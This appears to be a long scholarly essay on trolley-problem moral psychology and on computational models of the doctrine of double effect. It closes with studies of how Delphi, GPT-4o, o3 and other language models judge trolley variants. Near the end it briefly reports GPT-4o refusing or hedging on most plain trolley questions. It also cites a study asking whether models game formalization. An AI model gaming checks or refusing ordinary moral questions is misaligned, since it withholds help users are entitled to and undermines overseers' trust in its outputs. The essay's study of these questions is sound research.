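One experiment even led people to make moral criticisms when nobody had done anything wrong. Cushman and colleagues recount how the psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a particular word, such as "often", and then gave them innocent stories containing it. Some participants found fault with a student council officer who often picks discussion topics, and one called him a "popularity-seeking snob". The disgust influenced their judgment even though it came from the hypnosis. But this happened in only some participants, and their accusations were vague, so the experiment is not enough to conclude that ordinary verdicts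 on trolley cases arise in the same way.

Greene and Cushman accept much of Mikhail's objection. In the 2010 review, they and Young agree that unconscious mechanisms process information about agents, causes and intentions, that some of this processing may involve no emotion, and that fairly general principles such as double effect can describe its results. They add that feeling then helps to produce the verdict. On this account, the unconscious processing is an early stage of the automatic process, and controlled reasoning is still a separate process that can disagree with the automatic one. Cushman and Greene likewise treat attributions of cause and intention as inputs to intuitive moral judgment. For the sake of argument, they suppose an extremely simple next step, in which the mind condemns an agent whose action intentionally caused harm.

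Hauser and colleagues, including Mikhail and Cushman, allowed in 2007 that an appraisal system and emotion could both contribute to moral intuitions, perhaps at different times. Researchers still dispute whether emotion contributes to the verdict or only follows it. Mikhail concedes that even this difference may disappear when the brain is described at some levels.

Both sides now accept the part of premise 3 that concerns structured descriptions. Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, agrees that anyone who hears the Footbridge case builds a structured representation of the scene and fills in unstated facts, such as that the man will fall rather than float. But Greene sees no sign that any part of the brain is dedicated to moral thinking. The same systems do similar work when people think about other things. This counts against a special moral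 faculty but not against rules, since a person can use the same rule about causes in moral and nonmoral thinking.

The part of premise 3 about rules is harder to establish, because the obvious alternative is learned association. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) discusses research suggesting that people may acquire intuitions through sophisticated learning mechanisms. In the simplest kind of learning, an animal attaches a good or bad value to a type of action according to how it turned out before, without representing why. Such a process could give people a bad feeling about pushing others off high places, but it could not distinguish Loop from Man-in-Front, because the agent throws a switch in both. To distinguish them, the learner would have to attach the bad value to a feature of the whole plan, its use of harm as a means.

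At that point, an association differs little from a rule. An aversion to harm used as a means, whatever the weapon or setting, gives the same verdicts as a rule with one condition. The trolley data don't show whether such a rule guides people or merely fits their verdicts. Premise 3 is therefore fairly well supported for structured descriptions, plausible for one simple rule, and much less well supported for Mikhail's full set of rules.

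### Quick answers that save the five

Premise 2 is that *fast* verdicts track intention and causal role, but the main trolley experiments hardly tested speed. People taking the Moral Sense Test answered at their own pace, and the researchers discarded answers given in under four seconds. The researchers called the verdicts intuitive because people could not explain them. That is evidence about whether people can report their reasons, not about speed, since a slow verdict could be equally hard to explain.

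There is better evidence that people can begin the analysis of an action without deliberate reasoning. Cushman and Greene describe a study in which infants of six or seven months watched a hand reach repeatedly for objects. When the hand always chose a ball over the alternatives, the infants expected it to keep choosing the ball. When it always avoided the ball, they formed no expectation about what it would do next, although the evidence of a preference was equally strong. Infants that young are presumably not reasoning from a theory of action. But recognising that someone wants a ball is much simpler than working out that an agent in Loop needs a man's body to stop a trolley. An experimenter could test premise 2 directly by giving people Loop or Man-in-Front with a short deadline and checking that they had understood the track.

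Bence Bago and Wim De Neys more directly tested another claim about speed, that people reach the answer that saves the five only by correcting a first impulse to refuse. In the four experiments in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), participants answered each dilemma twice. They had to give the first answer quickly while doing a second task, which left little opportunity to deliberate. They could then take as long as they liked before giving a final answer.

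In more than 70% of the cases in which people chose the greater good after deliberating, they had already chosen it in their first answer. Only the remaining cases, in which people first refused and then changed their minds, fit Greene's picture of reasoning that overrides an intuition. Bago and De Neys propose that people often have two intuitions, one against the harm and one in favour of saving more lives, and that the verdict depends on how strong each is.

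The result is not very surprising when the choice is between one life and five, because nobody needs to concentrate to see that five is more than one. Comparing a certain death with a one-in-four chance of saving six people might take more thought, and quick approval might then be less common. The result also fits an awkward finding from the 2008 experiment, that the digits slowed approvals but did not make them rarer. If most people approve at once, a distraction should not stop them from approving, although it may slow them if they have to deal with a competing intuition first.

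A defender of Greene could object that no deadline rules out deliberation completely, so some participants may have had time to think the dilemma through. Even so, the usual pairing of intuition with prohibitions, and of reasoning with counting lives, seems too simple. People can count lives quickly, and they can reason their way to a prohibition, as Kant did when he concluded that one must not lie to a would-be murderer even to save a life. The speed of a verdict is therefore a poor guide to whether it rests on a prohibition or on a comparison of outcomes.

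This partly supports the argument against the split, because it places something like a principle of saving more lives among fast intuitions. But Bago and De Neys showed when people reach an answer, not how. A quick preference for saving the five could come from an unconscious rule, a comparison of two numbers, or sympathy that grows with the number of people in danger.

### How much of the split survives

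The argument could support a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong one is that there is no split, and that a single system of rules produces moral verdicts, which conscious reasoning at most repeats. The weak one is that people do have different processes, but these don't differ in whether they use rules.

The strong conclusion conflicts with much of the evidence. Distraction affects only some judgments, and conscious commitments influence verdicts only in some settings. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people whether murder is ever permissible for the sake of a greater good, and had them judge Switch and Footbridge. Cushman and colleagues report that people whose general views favoured good outcomes judged the two cases more consistently, but only when they saw the cases side by side rather than one after the other. If a single system of rules produced every moral judgment, it is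 hard to see why the way the cases were presented should determine whether people's stated principles had any effect.

Further evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weakened emotions but agree with everyone else that it is wrong to throw a baby in a dumpster to avoid the burden of raising it. The 2010 review suggests that they may reason their way to this judgment, either from an explicit norm or by weighing the burden on the mother against the harm to the child. Healthy people can presumably reach the same judgment without such reasoning.

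Some explicit principles don't resemble intuitions. Cushman and Greene give the example of American rules of evidence, which can keep reliable and relevant information from a jury because the police collected it improperly. They find this counterintuitive and expect others would too if the accused were a murderer. Courts keep the rule because it discourages police misconduct across many trials. Nobody arrives at such a rule through intuitions about individual cases, and someone who relied only on intuition would probably abandon it once it let a guilty person go free.

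Intuition and principle do influence each other. Cushman and Greene report a survey of about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Participants judged a case like Switch and a case like Footbridge, and were later asked whether they accepted the principle of double effect. Those who had judged the Switch-like case first were about 30% more likely to accept it than those who had judged the Footbridge-like case first, and the effect was just as strong among specialists in ethics. So even an expert's explicit principles may depend partly on the intuitions she happened to have a few minutes earlier.

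The weak conclusion is much better supported, and dual-process theorists have come close to accepting it. The 2010 review assigns a principle in favour of the greatest welfare to the controlled process, and tentatively assigns a principle against using harm as a means to the automatic one. If both processes use principles, the difference between them cannot be that one has rules and the other has none. The weak conclusion also does not depend on Mikhail's prohibition of battery or his four-part defence, because a single unconscious rule would be enough to support it. It would fail only if intuition contained no rules and merely produced verdicts that a rule happens to fit.

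Even if intuitions are computed from rules, a written principle may not match the intuition it is meant to express. Cushman and Greene illustrate this with causation. On one familiar definition, an act causes an event if the event would not have happened without the act. Suppose that Frank beats Bruce in a shooting competition. Without the prize money, Bruce cancels his trip home for Thanksgiving, so he is not there to save his aunt Mary when she chokes on a cranberry. By this definition, Frank's shot caused her death, but hardly anyone would say so. Intuitive judgments of cause depend partly on what the agent intended or could have foreseen, which the definition leaves out. An explicit rule and an unconscious one could therefore both be stated as a ban on causing harm, yet give different verdicts on Frank.

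## Programs that represent intention and causation before judging

A programmer who wants a computer to apply the principle of double effect has to define "cause", "intend" and "means" exactly. Several researchers have written such definitions. Their programs explicitly represent the causes and intentions in an act before judging it, which people do unconsciously according to UMG. The subtitle of Luke Swartz's *Silicon at the Switch* describes the work as a computational moral grammar for solving trolley problems. To write such a program, the programmer has to settle questions that a verbal statement of the principle leaves open, above all which harms count as intended.

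### Labels for intentional killing

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, the computer scientists Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote logic programs for six trolley cases, including the four used here. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules of the form "A if B and C", and the computer works out what follows. The input for Man-in-Front is a short list of facts, including that a heavy rock is on the side track and a man called Jack is in front of it. The program derives the consequences of each decision. If the agent throws the switch, the trolley turns, one man dies and the rock slows the trolley. If the agent only watches, five people die.

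The program then discards any decision that involves an intentional killing and selects the remaining one with the fewest deaths. In Man-in-Front, it selects throwing the switch. In Loop, with only a man on the side track, it discards throwing the switch and selects watching. The results agree with Mikhail's verdicts in all six cases. The program also picks what to do, whereas Mikhail's derivation for Switch establishes only that the agent *may* throw the switch.

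The program identifies a killing as intentional only because Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a rule that classifies it as intentional. In Loop, the rule is roughly that a killing is intentional if a human being slows the trolley, and unintentional if an inanimate object does. In Switch, they simply label the death unintentional. These programs apply the distinction between means and side effect correctly, but they don't derive it from the causes.

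The Man-in-Front program's verdict depends on which facts the programmer includes. The program describes the rock as heavy and on the side track, but describes Jack only as a human in front of the rock. If another programmer added that Jack is also on the side track, which is true in the story, and that he is heavy, which may well be true, the rules would imply that Jack slows the trolley. The program would then count the killing as intentional and reject the act it had recommended.

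### What would have happened without the harm

Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* replaces these labels with a counterfactual test. When an agent acts to reach a goal and the act also causes harm, the harm is a means if the agent would not have reached the goal had the harm not happened. Otherwise it is a side effect.

The program evaluates the sentence with a three-step procedure adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It finds an explanation for what happened, removes the harm without changing anything that came before it, and recalculates the consequences. The earlier events must stay fixed because if we only imagined that the man in Loop had not been hit, we might suppose that the agent had never thrown the switch, and we would learn nothing about the part the collision played in her plan.

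Their program for Loop has four lines:

- The five are saved if the trolley hits the man.
- The trolley hits the man if it is on the side track and he is too.
- The trolley is on the side track if the agent diverts it.
- The man is on the side track.

The program infers that the agent diverted the trolley, since nothing else would explain the collision and the rescue. It then removes the collision but leaves the trolley and the man on the side track. The first line no longer yields a rescue, so "If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have been saved" is true. The program forbids the act because the collision is a means of saving the five.

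This program contains no line about the man's death, but we can add one: "The man dies if the trolley hits him." If we switch off only the death, the trolley still hits him and the five are still saved, so the death is a side effect. The program forbids diverting the trolley in Loop only because Pereira and Saptawijaya chose to test the collision rather than the death.

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) reaches the same result with a different method. The program's input is an influence diagram, a network that shows an agent's choices, the states of the world that depend on them, and how much the agent values each outcome. The program calculates the agent's best plan from the diagram, then removes a set of effects and calculates the best plan again. The agent intends that set of effects if the best plan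 changes and removing only part of the set would not have changed it. Throwing a switch has a small negative value in the diagram, so the agent does not throw one without a reason.

In Switch, the agent would throw the switch even if the one man's collision and death were not in the diagram, so she intends neither. If the five were not in it, she would have no reason to act, so she does intend to save them. In Loop the two removals have different results:

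| What we remove from Loop | Are the five saved? | Would the agent still throw the switch? | Does she intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's death | Yes | Yes | No |
| The collision with the man | No | No | Yes |

Pereira and Saptawijaya's test requires the programmer to specify the agent's goal, while Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' test can infer it from what she does. Their method also evaluates a whole plan. For example, a trolley might be heading for one person, with five people on a side track and an empty track branching off that side track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, which looks terrible by itself, but nobody will die if the agent also intends to throw the second switch. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to find the first throw permissible for this reason, although they did not test this.

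Counterfactual tests can give the wrong answer when several causes would each have been enough. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe two allied countries that bomb civilians to frighten an enemy into surrendering, where either country's bombing would have worked alone. If one country had killed nobody, the war would still have ended, so the simple test classifies each country's killings as a side effect. They avoid this by removing both sets of killings together, but the programmer has to know to run that test. The definition used by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues handles such cases more easily because it already includes removing several effects at once.

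### The closeness problem

Both tests imply that the agent in Loop intends the collision but not the death, so she could claim that she never meant to kill the man. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the two events seem too closely connected for someone to intend one without the other. Mikhail's prohibition of battery rules out this excuse because she still intends the collision.

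An agent could extend this excuse by saying that she needs something heavy to stay in contact with the trolley until it stops, but does not need it to crush anyone. If the diagram had separate entries for the contact, the crushing and the death, removing the crushing would leave her plan unchanged, so she would intend only the contact, which is often harmless. A modeller who instead combined all three in one entry, "the trolley kills the man", would find that she intends to kill him. All these diagrams describe the same events, so the test gives a definite answer only after someone has decided how finely to divide them.

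In Pereira and Saptawijaya's model of terror bombing, the bombs kill civilians, the killings terrify the enemy, and the terror ends the war. If the enemy's belief that the civilians are dead depends on the deaths, then the deaths are a means to ending the war, even when the bomber says he needs only the belief. Removing the deaths from the model also removes the belief, and the war goes on. His excuse works only if the modeller makes the belief depend on something else, such as the sight of the explosions.

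Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a test that removes more than a single event. They describe each case in a formal logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus, which can express how things change over time and what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Their input consists of logical formulas, 39 for a version of Switch and 38 for a version of Footbridge, and a number for the value of each effect. In both versions the trolley threatens two people instead of five. The output is whether an action complies with double effect, which it does if:

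1. the action is not forbidden in itself;
2. its net benefit exceeds a chosen threshold;
3. the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
4. no bad effect is a means to a good one.

To check condition 4, the program deletes every formula that mentions any person or thing involved in the harm, then works out whether the good effect still follows. In Switch, it deletes everything about the man on the side track, and the two people still survive. In Footbridge, the people do not survive once the man who is pushed is deleted, so pushing him fails the condition. The computer took about half a second to establish that Switch satisfies condition 4, and about a tenth of that time to establish that Footbridge violates it.

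The first three conditions hold in both Switch and Footbridge, so only the deletion test distinguishes the two cases. The logic has a symbol for intention, but intention in that sense is the same in both. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord encoded an obligation to save the two people, and the program infers from it that the agent intends to save them. It does not infer that she intends the man's death, even when she pushes him.

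They did not simulate Loop, but under the test the man's death would count as a means, because without him the trolley would come round and hit the people on the main line. The agent cannot separate the death from the collision, because the man is involved in both and the program deletes him altogether. This removes the closeness problem without any rule about battery.

Deleting the man is too crude a test. In Greene and colleagues' story of the man who blocks a narrow footbridge, it classes his death as a side effect, since the agent could reach the switch more easily without him. The test can also err the other way, by classing a side effect as a means. Suppose a drug cures a patient but first makes her hair fall out. Deleting everything that mentions the patient leaves nobody to cure, so her hair loss counts as a means to her recovery and the doctor may not prescribe the drug. Govindarajulu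 and Bringsjord admit that their definition is imperfect and becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object.

Their condition 1 also rejects any forbidden action at once, so double effect cannot excuse one as it can in Mikhail's model. Switch passes only because turning a trolley is not on the list of forbidden actions. If someone added Mikhail's prohibition of knowingly causing harmful contact, Switch would fail too. But the framework is flexible. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) reports that researchers have used the same logic to model several versions of double effect, as well as weakness of will and virtue ethics.

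### Acting because harm will occur

Some philosophers think that diverting the trolley in Loop is permissible, and Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is meant to explain why. Kamm distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occurs from acting *because* it will occur. On this view, the agent in Loop relies on the trolley hitting the man but does not aim at it. She diverts the trolley to get it away from the five. This creates a new problem, since the track leads back to them, but she goes ahead because she knows the trolley will hit the man and so won't reach them.

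Pereira and Saptawijaya turn this into another counterfactual. They compare Loop with a case in which the agent diverts the trolley onto an empty side track and also pushes a man onto that track. In that case, the counterfactual "If the man had not been pushed, he would not have been hit" is true, and both doctrines forbid the plan. In Loop, the counterfactual does not hold because the man was already on the track and nobody pushed him, and the program permits the act under triple effect but still forbids it under double effect.

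This probably does not capture Kamm's distinction, which concerns the agent's reason for acting. The program checks only whether the agent did something extra to put the victim in place. The civilians in the terror-bombing case were also already in place, because they live in the city, so the same check would seem to excuse the bomber. To prevent this, the program would have to represent the difference between "because" and "in order that" directly, and none of its four lines about Loop does so.

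### How closely a program matches people's answers

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared their model with the answers of 100 people recruited online. The 11 versions of the story all had the structure of Switch, but the numbers of people varied, and in some the agent's brother was on one of the tracks. After reading that a man called Hank had thrown the switch, participants said whether this was permissible and whether he had done it in order to kill the people on the side track.

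An observer in these stories does not know what Hank wants. The model gives the observer starting assumptions, such as a small chance that Hank wants people dead and a slightly better than even chance that he thinks loved ones matter more. It then updates these based on what he did. If he diverts a trolley from one stranger towards two, the most likely explanation is that he meant to kill them. If the one person he saves is his brother, loyalty is a better explanation. Unlike Mikhail's presumption of good intentions, this calculation can estimate the strength of contrary evidence, and it also covers family ties.

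The model's predictions correlated closely with people's average answers (0.97, where 1 is perfect). It had five adjustable parameters, and a version with three did almost as well (0.95). People found the act more permissible the more lives it saved, and less permissible if it killed the brother.

But every victim in this experiment was on an ordinary side track, so the close fit does not show that the model captures the distinction between means and side effect. For Loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues claim only that it correctly predicts lower approval than in Switch. Their published formula makes a more exact check possible. In it, *p* is the probability that the agent intended harm, and *d* is the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

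```
chance of judging the act permissible = 0.8 × I + 0.2 × L

I = 1 / (1 + e^(-7(0.3 - p)))
L = 1 / (1 + e^(-0.3d))
```

In all four trolley cases, *d* is 4 and *L* is about 0.77. If an observer is sure the agent intended no harm, *I* is 0.89 and the formula gives 87%. If she is sure the agent intended harm, *I* is close to zero and the formula gives 16%. The table compares these values with the percentages from the Moral Sense Test.

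| Case | Intended harm? | Formula | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | 87% | 89% |
| Footbridge | Yes | 16% | 11% |
| Man-in-Front | No | 87% | 72% |
| Loop, if the collision counts as harm | Yes | 16% | 56% |
| Loop, if only the death counts | No | 87% | 56% |

The check is rough, since the parameters come from other people's answers to other stories. Still, the formula predicts responses well for Switch and Footbridge and badly for Loop, much as Mikhail's rules do. Whether the collision counts as harm changes the prediction for Loop by 71 percentage points, and people's actual responses fall between the two values. One could match them exactly by assuming that 44% of people count the collision as harm, but that would be choosing a number to fit the result.

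The formula already combines a rule about intention with a count of lives. Kleiman-Weiner, Levine and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum later proposed to go further with a single computational model that unites deontology, consequentialism and contractualism, which bases morality on what people could agree to. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Reverse-Engineering the Moral Mind* describes the project.

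### Who writes the input

People in the trolley experiments read a story, but these programs start from a structure that a researcher has extracted from one. The researcher has decided that the collision and the death are separate events, that the track rejoins the main line, and that one man's body can stop a trolley. Mikhail's conversion rules describe this step but don't give an algorithm for it. Once the structure is complete, the remaining calculation is short enough that a person could do most of it in her head.

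If the agent is itself a machine, a program that judges its actions also needs a way to learn its intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars behave identically, but only the one without that intention complies with the doctrine of double effect. To check a system, they therefore need access to at least its intentions and what it treats as forbidden. They consider it impossible to verify a system that reveals only its actions. The system could describe its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on whether those descriptions were truthful.

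A language model could write out the structure of a story about human agents and leave the verdict to a formal system. An early example is *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024), in which GPT-3.5-turbo translates moral principles and facts into the programming language Prolog so that a solver can check an explanation. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024) is closer to what is needed for a trolley story, because its model extracts a graph of causes and effects from a document and changes parts of the graph to see what would have followed. However, the language model also works out the consequences and evaluates its own graph, so a misreading of the story could affect every step.

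Some work of this kind represents features other than those that matter in Loop. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) uses trees of harms and benefits generated by a language model to decide whether a request to an AI system is safe. Human annotators agreed with the generated features most of the time, though agreement varied considerably. A separate step weighs the features as in a cost-benefit analysis, so it resembles Mikhail's comparison of good and bad effects more than his condition about means. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) expresses moral judgment in the notation of causal models, using a template in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable patient. In this theory, people compress complicated situations to fit the template. But Loop and Man-in-Front have the same agent and the same victim, so the compressed versions would differ only if the agent's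 intention had already been established.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B reads passages of text, picks out the ethical dilemmas and encodes each one for Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. The prompt instructs the model to make the two duties in a dilemma mutually exclusive where possible, for example by asserting X for one and not-X for the other. Any conflict Z3 finds may therefore come from the instruction as much as from the story. Z3 can detect a contradiction between two formulas, but it cannot check whether either formula accurately represents the passage.

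### Errors in translation

The clearest figures on how often language models mistranslate text into logic come from outside ethics. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) concerns proofs that computer programs work correctly. A language model translated single steps of reasoning into logic, and 83.3% of the translations in a sample were accurate. It did well on pure mathematics but had difficulty with some structural and semantic translations. A program representing a trolley case needs every line to be right. Pereira and Saptawijaya's program for the Loop trolley case has four lines. Even if the same accuracy held for each line, and errors were independent, a model would get all four right only 48% of the time.

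One wrong line may be enough to reverse the verdict. If the model leaves out that the side track rejoins the main line, it has described Switch, and any of these systems will then reason correctly from that description and permit the act. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) identifies programs that run but misstate the text as a key risk of automatic translation. Its method discards translations that contradict themselves or leave the answer ambiguous, but this would not help here because a description of Switch is consistent.

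Legal texts present the opposite difficulty, which is knowing how much to add. *Know Your Limits* (2026) identifies translation as the main bottleneck in systems that combine language models with logic, and reports that translations remained incomplete or incorrect even with explicit instructions to state hidden assumptions. Language models often judged that a conclusion followed from a contract when the solver could not derive it, because the translation lacked a necessary assumption. The models' answers were more often correct, but they relied on assumptions that were not in the text. Trolley stories depend heavily on such assumptions. Unless the translation includes the fact that a man's body can stop the trolley, the solver cannot derive the rescue in Loop. But a translator that freely adds plausible facts might also add that Jack is heavy enough to stop the trolley in Man-in-Front.

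Even with a correct causal structure, a system can reach the wrong answer if it makes mistakes in reasoning about that structure. In a small test reported in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), language models correctly answered 20 of 25 questions about diagrams in which events trigger or prevent one another. The prompts described the causes and their timing in detail, so the models did not have to extract them from a story. This is a reason to leave the counterfactual step to a formal system, which will calculate correctly from its input, even if that input is wrong.

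Researchers would need a correct structure for comparison to measure translation errors in moral stories. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules, supplies a reference Prolog program for every problem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examines whether successful proofs rest on faithful translations in the harder case where models invent their own terms and starting assumptions and no reference exists. For trolley stories, people's answers to the linguistic probes of Levine and colleagues could serve as a reference. If most readers agree that the woman in Loop saved the five by causing the trolley to hit the man, a structure that puts the collision on a side branch is a mistranslation, even if many people share the verdict derived from it.

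## What language models do with trolley variants

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Unlike programs that apply double effect by logic, it takes a story as written and produces a verdict without anyone having given it conversion rules or deontic rules. If its verdicts still depended on whether harm was a means or a side effect, training on text would have given it something like an operative principle, or at least a pattern of verdicts that fits one.

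### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, presented Delphi, a network that predicts how people judge everyday situations. They started with a version of T5-11B, Google's 11-billion-parameter language model, that had been trained further on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments, mostly by educated white Americans whom researchers had recruited online. Given a short description of an act, Delphi outputs a class (good, bad or discretionary) and a phrase such as "It's rude".

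*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traces Delphi's method to Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about cases and look for the patterns behind them. It cites Mikhail's 2007 article as one of the first attempts to do this in a laboratory. Rawls and Mikhail wanted principles that someone could write down, but Delphi's training produces 11 billion numerical parameters.

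Delphi's answers matched people's on 92.8% of the judgments left out of its training data, and GPT-4's matched on 79.5% without being shown any examples. Most of these judgments concern ordinary conduct, so the match is weak evidence about anything as intricate as Loop. Delphi's output also changes with the agent's goal, which is better evidence. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues also found that Delphi learned more from a mixture of simple acts ("speaking") and elaborated ones ("speaking loudly in a library") than from a set of simple acts seven times as large. One would expect this if the network learned how the parts of an act combine. But it might have learned only that the word "save" makes a description more acceptable and "please" does not.

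Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi on questionnaires and dilemmas from psychology. Delphi answered "It's ok" to Switch and "It's not ok" to Footbridge, as most people do. It also labelled the sacrifice wrong in eight other dilemmas, including one about a crying baby. Fraser and colleagues had expected it to reject Switch too, because it had rejected every questionnaire item that endorsed harming some people for a greater good. They suggest that Delphi may have treated "push him" as more violent than "pull the switch". Two prompts are not enough to rule this out.

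Delphi's answers about omissions look a little more human. It judged it wrong to torture an innocent person to prevent a bombing, but it labelled *not* torturing the person discretionary rather than right. Fraser and colleagues think this fits the view that letting many people come to harm is bad but actively harming one is worse. A simpler explanation is that Delphi handled negation poorly, since its answers were less definite whenever a prompt described not doing something. It also disagreed with both the claim that an action that conforms to tradition can never be wrong and the claim that such an action may be wrong.

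Delphi did not distinguish between moral and conventional rules as Turiel does. It labelled 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. But Jiang and colleagues had deliberately mixed the two kinds of rule in the training data because they doubt that the distinction is coherent. The result is therefore better evidence about the data than about what a network can learn.

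Jiang and colleagues concluded that a system trained only on examples would inherit people's prejudices, and in the journal version they tested a hybrid that adds explicit rules. Given "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the hybrid collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole sentence, on paraphrases and on the parts. It adds verdicts from rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Delphi labels achieving a greater good positive and mass genocide negative, so some of the verdicts conflict. A solver looks for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict one another, giving Delphi's verdict on the whole sentence three times the weight of a rule. The majority verdict in that set becomes the hybrid's answer. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on difficult queries from the public demonstration and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank.

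Another model generates a list of likely causes and effects, and the program applies the rules by counting the morally loaded words in that list. If protecting life features more strongly than killing, the program tends to treat the killing as neutral. It would probably give the same judgment for Loop and Man-in-Front, because both contain the same killing and the same rescue. Jiang and colleagues mention double effect as a rule that psychologists have proposed, but they did not build it into the program.

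### Newer models on Switch and Footbridge

Researchers now mostly test general-purpose models. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of the eight endorsed pulling the lever in Switch and one declined to choose. Six rejected pushing the man in Footbridge, one declined to choose, and Google's Gemini endorsed it. The paper concludes that the models gave personal force and intention the same significance people do. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because Footbridge differs from Switch in both respects and a model might be responding to only one of them, or to neither.

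In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) varied the prompts more systematically to check an earlier claim that models trained to reason are more willing to sacrifice one person for five. Only two of the four OpenAI models he tested, o3-mini and o3, generate reasoning before they answer. He sent each prompt to each model 100 times. One prompt described the case in full and asked whether the user should act. Another asked whether the act was morally permissible.

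| Model | Switch, "should I?" with description | Switch, "permissible?" | Footbridge, "should I?" with description | Footbridge, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 94% | 97% | 43% | 9% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that favoured the sacrifice. The newest of these versions dates from April 2025, so the table is not a guide to the latest systems, but it shows how much the answers can depend on the question.

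On the Moral Sense Test, 89% of people judged it permissible to act in Switch and 11% in Footbridge. The four models come close to the human figure on Switch but range from 0% to 92% on Footbridge, even though one company made them all. Their answers would probably vary much less if training on text reliably produced a single rule about such cases.

The reasoning models endorsed pushing more often than GPT-4o did, as one might expect from dual-process theory. But GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering, endorsed it most often. Its answers are hard to interpret, because on Switch it answered "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

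o3 was also far more likely to tell the user to push the man than to call pushing him permissible, even though an act that someone should do must at least be permissible. The two prompts may have presented the case differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but no single deontic rule would give both answers.

### The same dilemma in six languages

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, a set of dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Each dilemma offers two actions, and three people chose between them in each language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on UniMoral and three other collections. It scored how well the models' choices on UniMoral matched the majority choice in each language, with 1 as a perfect score.

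| Language | Score on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues argue that translation cannot be the main reason for the gap, because people judged the dilemmas separately in each language. This is only partly convincing, because stilted wording could still make the Hindi versions harder. Kumar and Jurgens prepared the dilemmas in English, using a language model and Reddit posts, then translated them with software and checked the translations by hand. With only three people per dilemma, a majority may also be just two votes to one.

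If UMG is right that the rules apply to act trees, translating Loop and Man-in-Front should preserve the difference between their verdicts, even if it makes all the answers stricter or more lenient. UniMoral can't test this because Kumar and Jurgens varied influences such as emotion, culture and legality, but did not write pairs that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

### Famous cases, refusals and stated reasons

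Philosophers and psychologists have written about Switch and Footbridge for decades, often reporting how people answer. A model trained on this literature can connect Switch with "yes" and Footbridge with "no" without working out what causes what. Some prompts contain strong clues to their source. Himmelreich's original prompt, taken from the study he was checking, begins "You know the Trolley Problem". *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which presents a method for giving psychological tests to language models, uses a passage in which "Mrs. Foot has arranged" for a workman to be on the side track. This joke about Philippa Foot would help a model recognise the text.

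Farid and colleagues looked for copying in the responses of OLMo-2-32B, a model whose training data researchers can search. Only about 3% of the words in its English responses matched passages in that data verbatim. The model was therefore not copying its answers, but it could still have learned the textbook verdict on a case like Footbridge from its training data and reworded it.

Safety training, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers, can also make the model decline to advise on killing, whatever rule it might otherwise apply. Asked simply whether the user should pull the lever, GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time and no 17%, and it refused or gave no clear answer in the remaining 69%. When Himmelreich described the scenario or asked about permissibility, it endorsed pulling the lever almost every time. He concludes that the refusals were not moral judgments. Nine days earlier, the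 same version of the model had said yes to the original prompt 30% of the time, and he suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or servers in between.

*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning, scores each refusal as a choice to do nothing. If Himmelreich had counted unclear answers and refusals this way, the results would have shown GPT-4o leaving the trolley alone 86% of the time. This method is suited to finding out what would happen if the model controlled the switch, but not to identifying the principle behind its answers.

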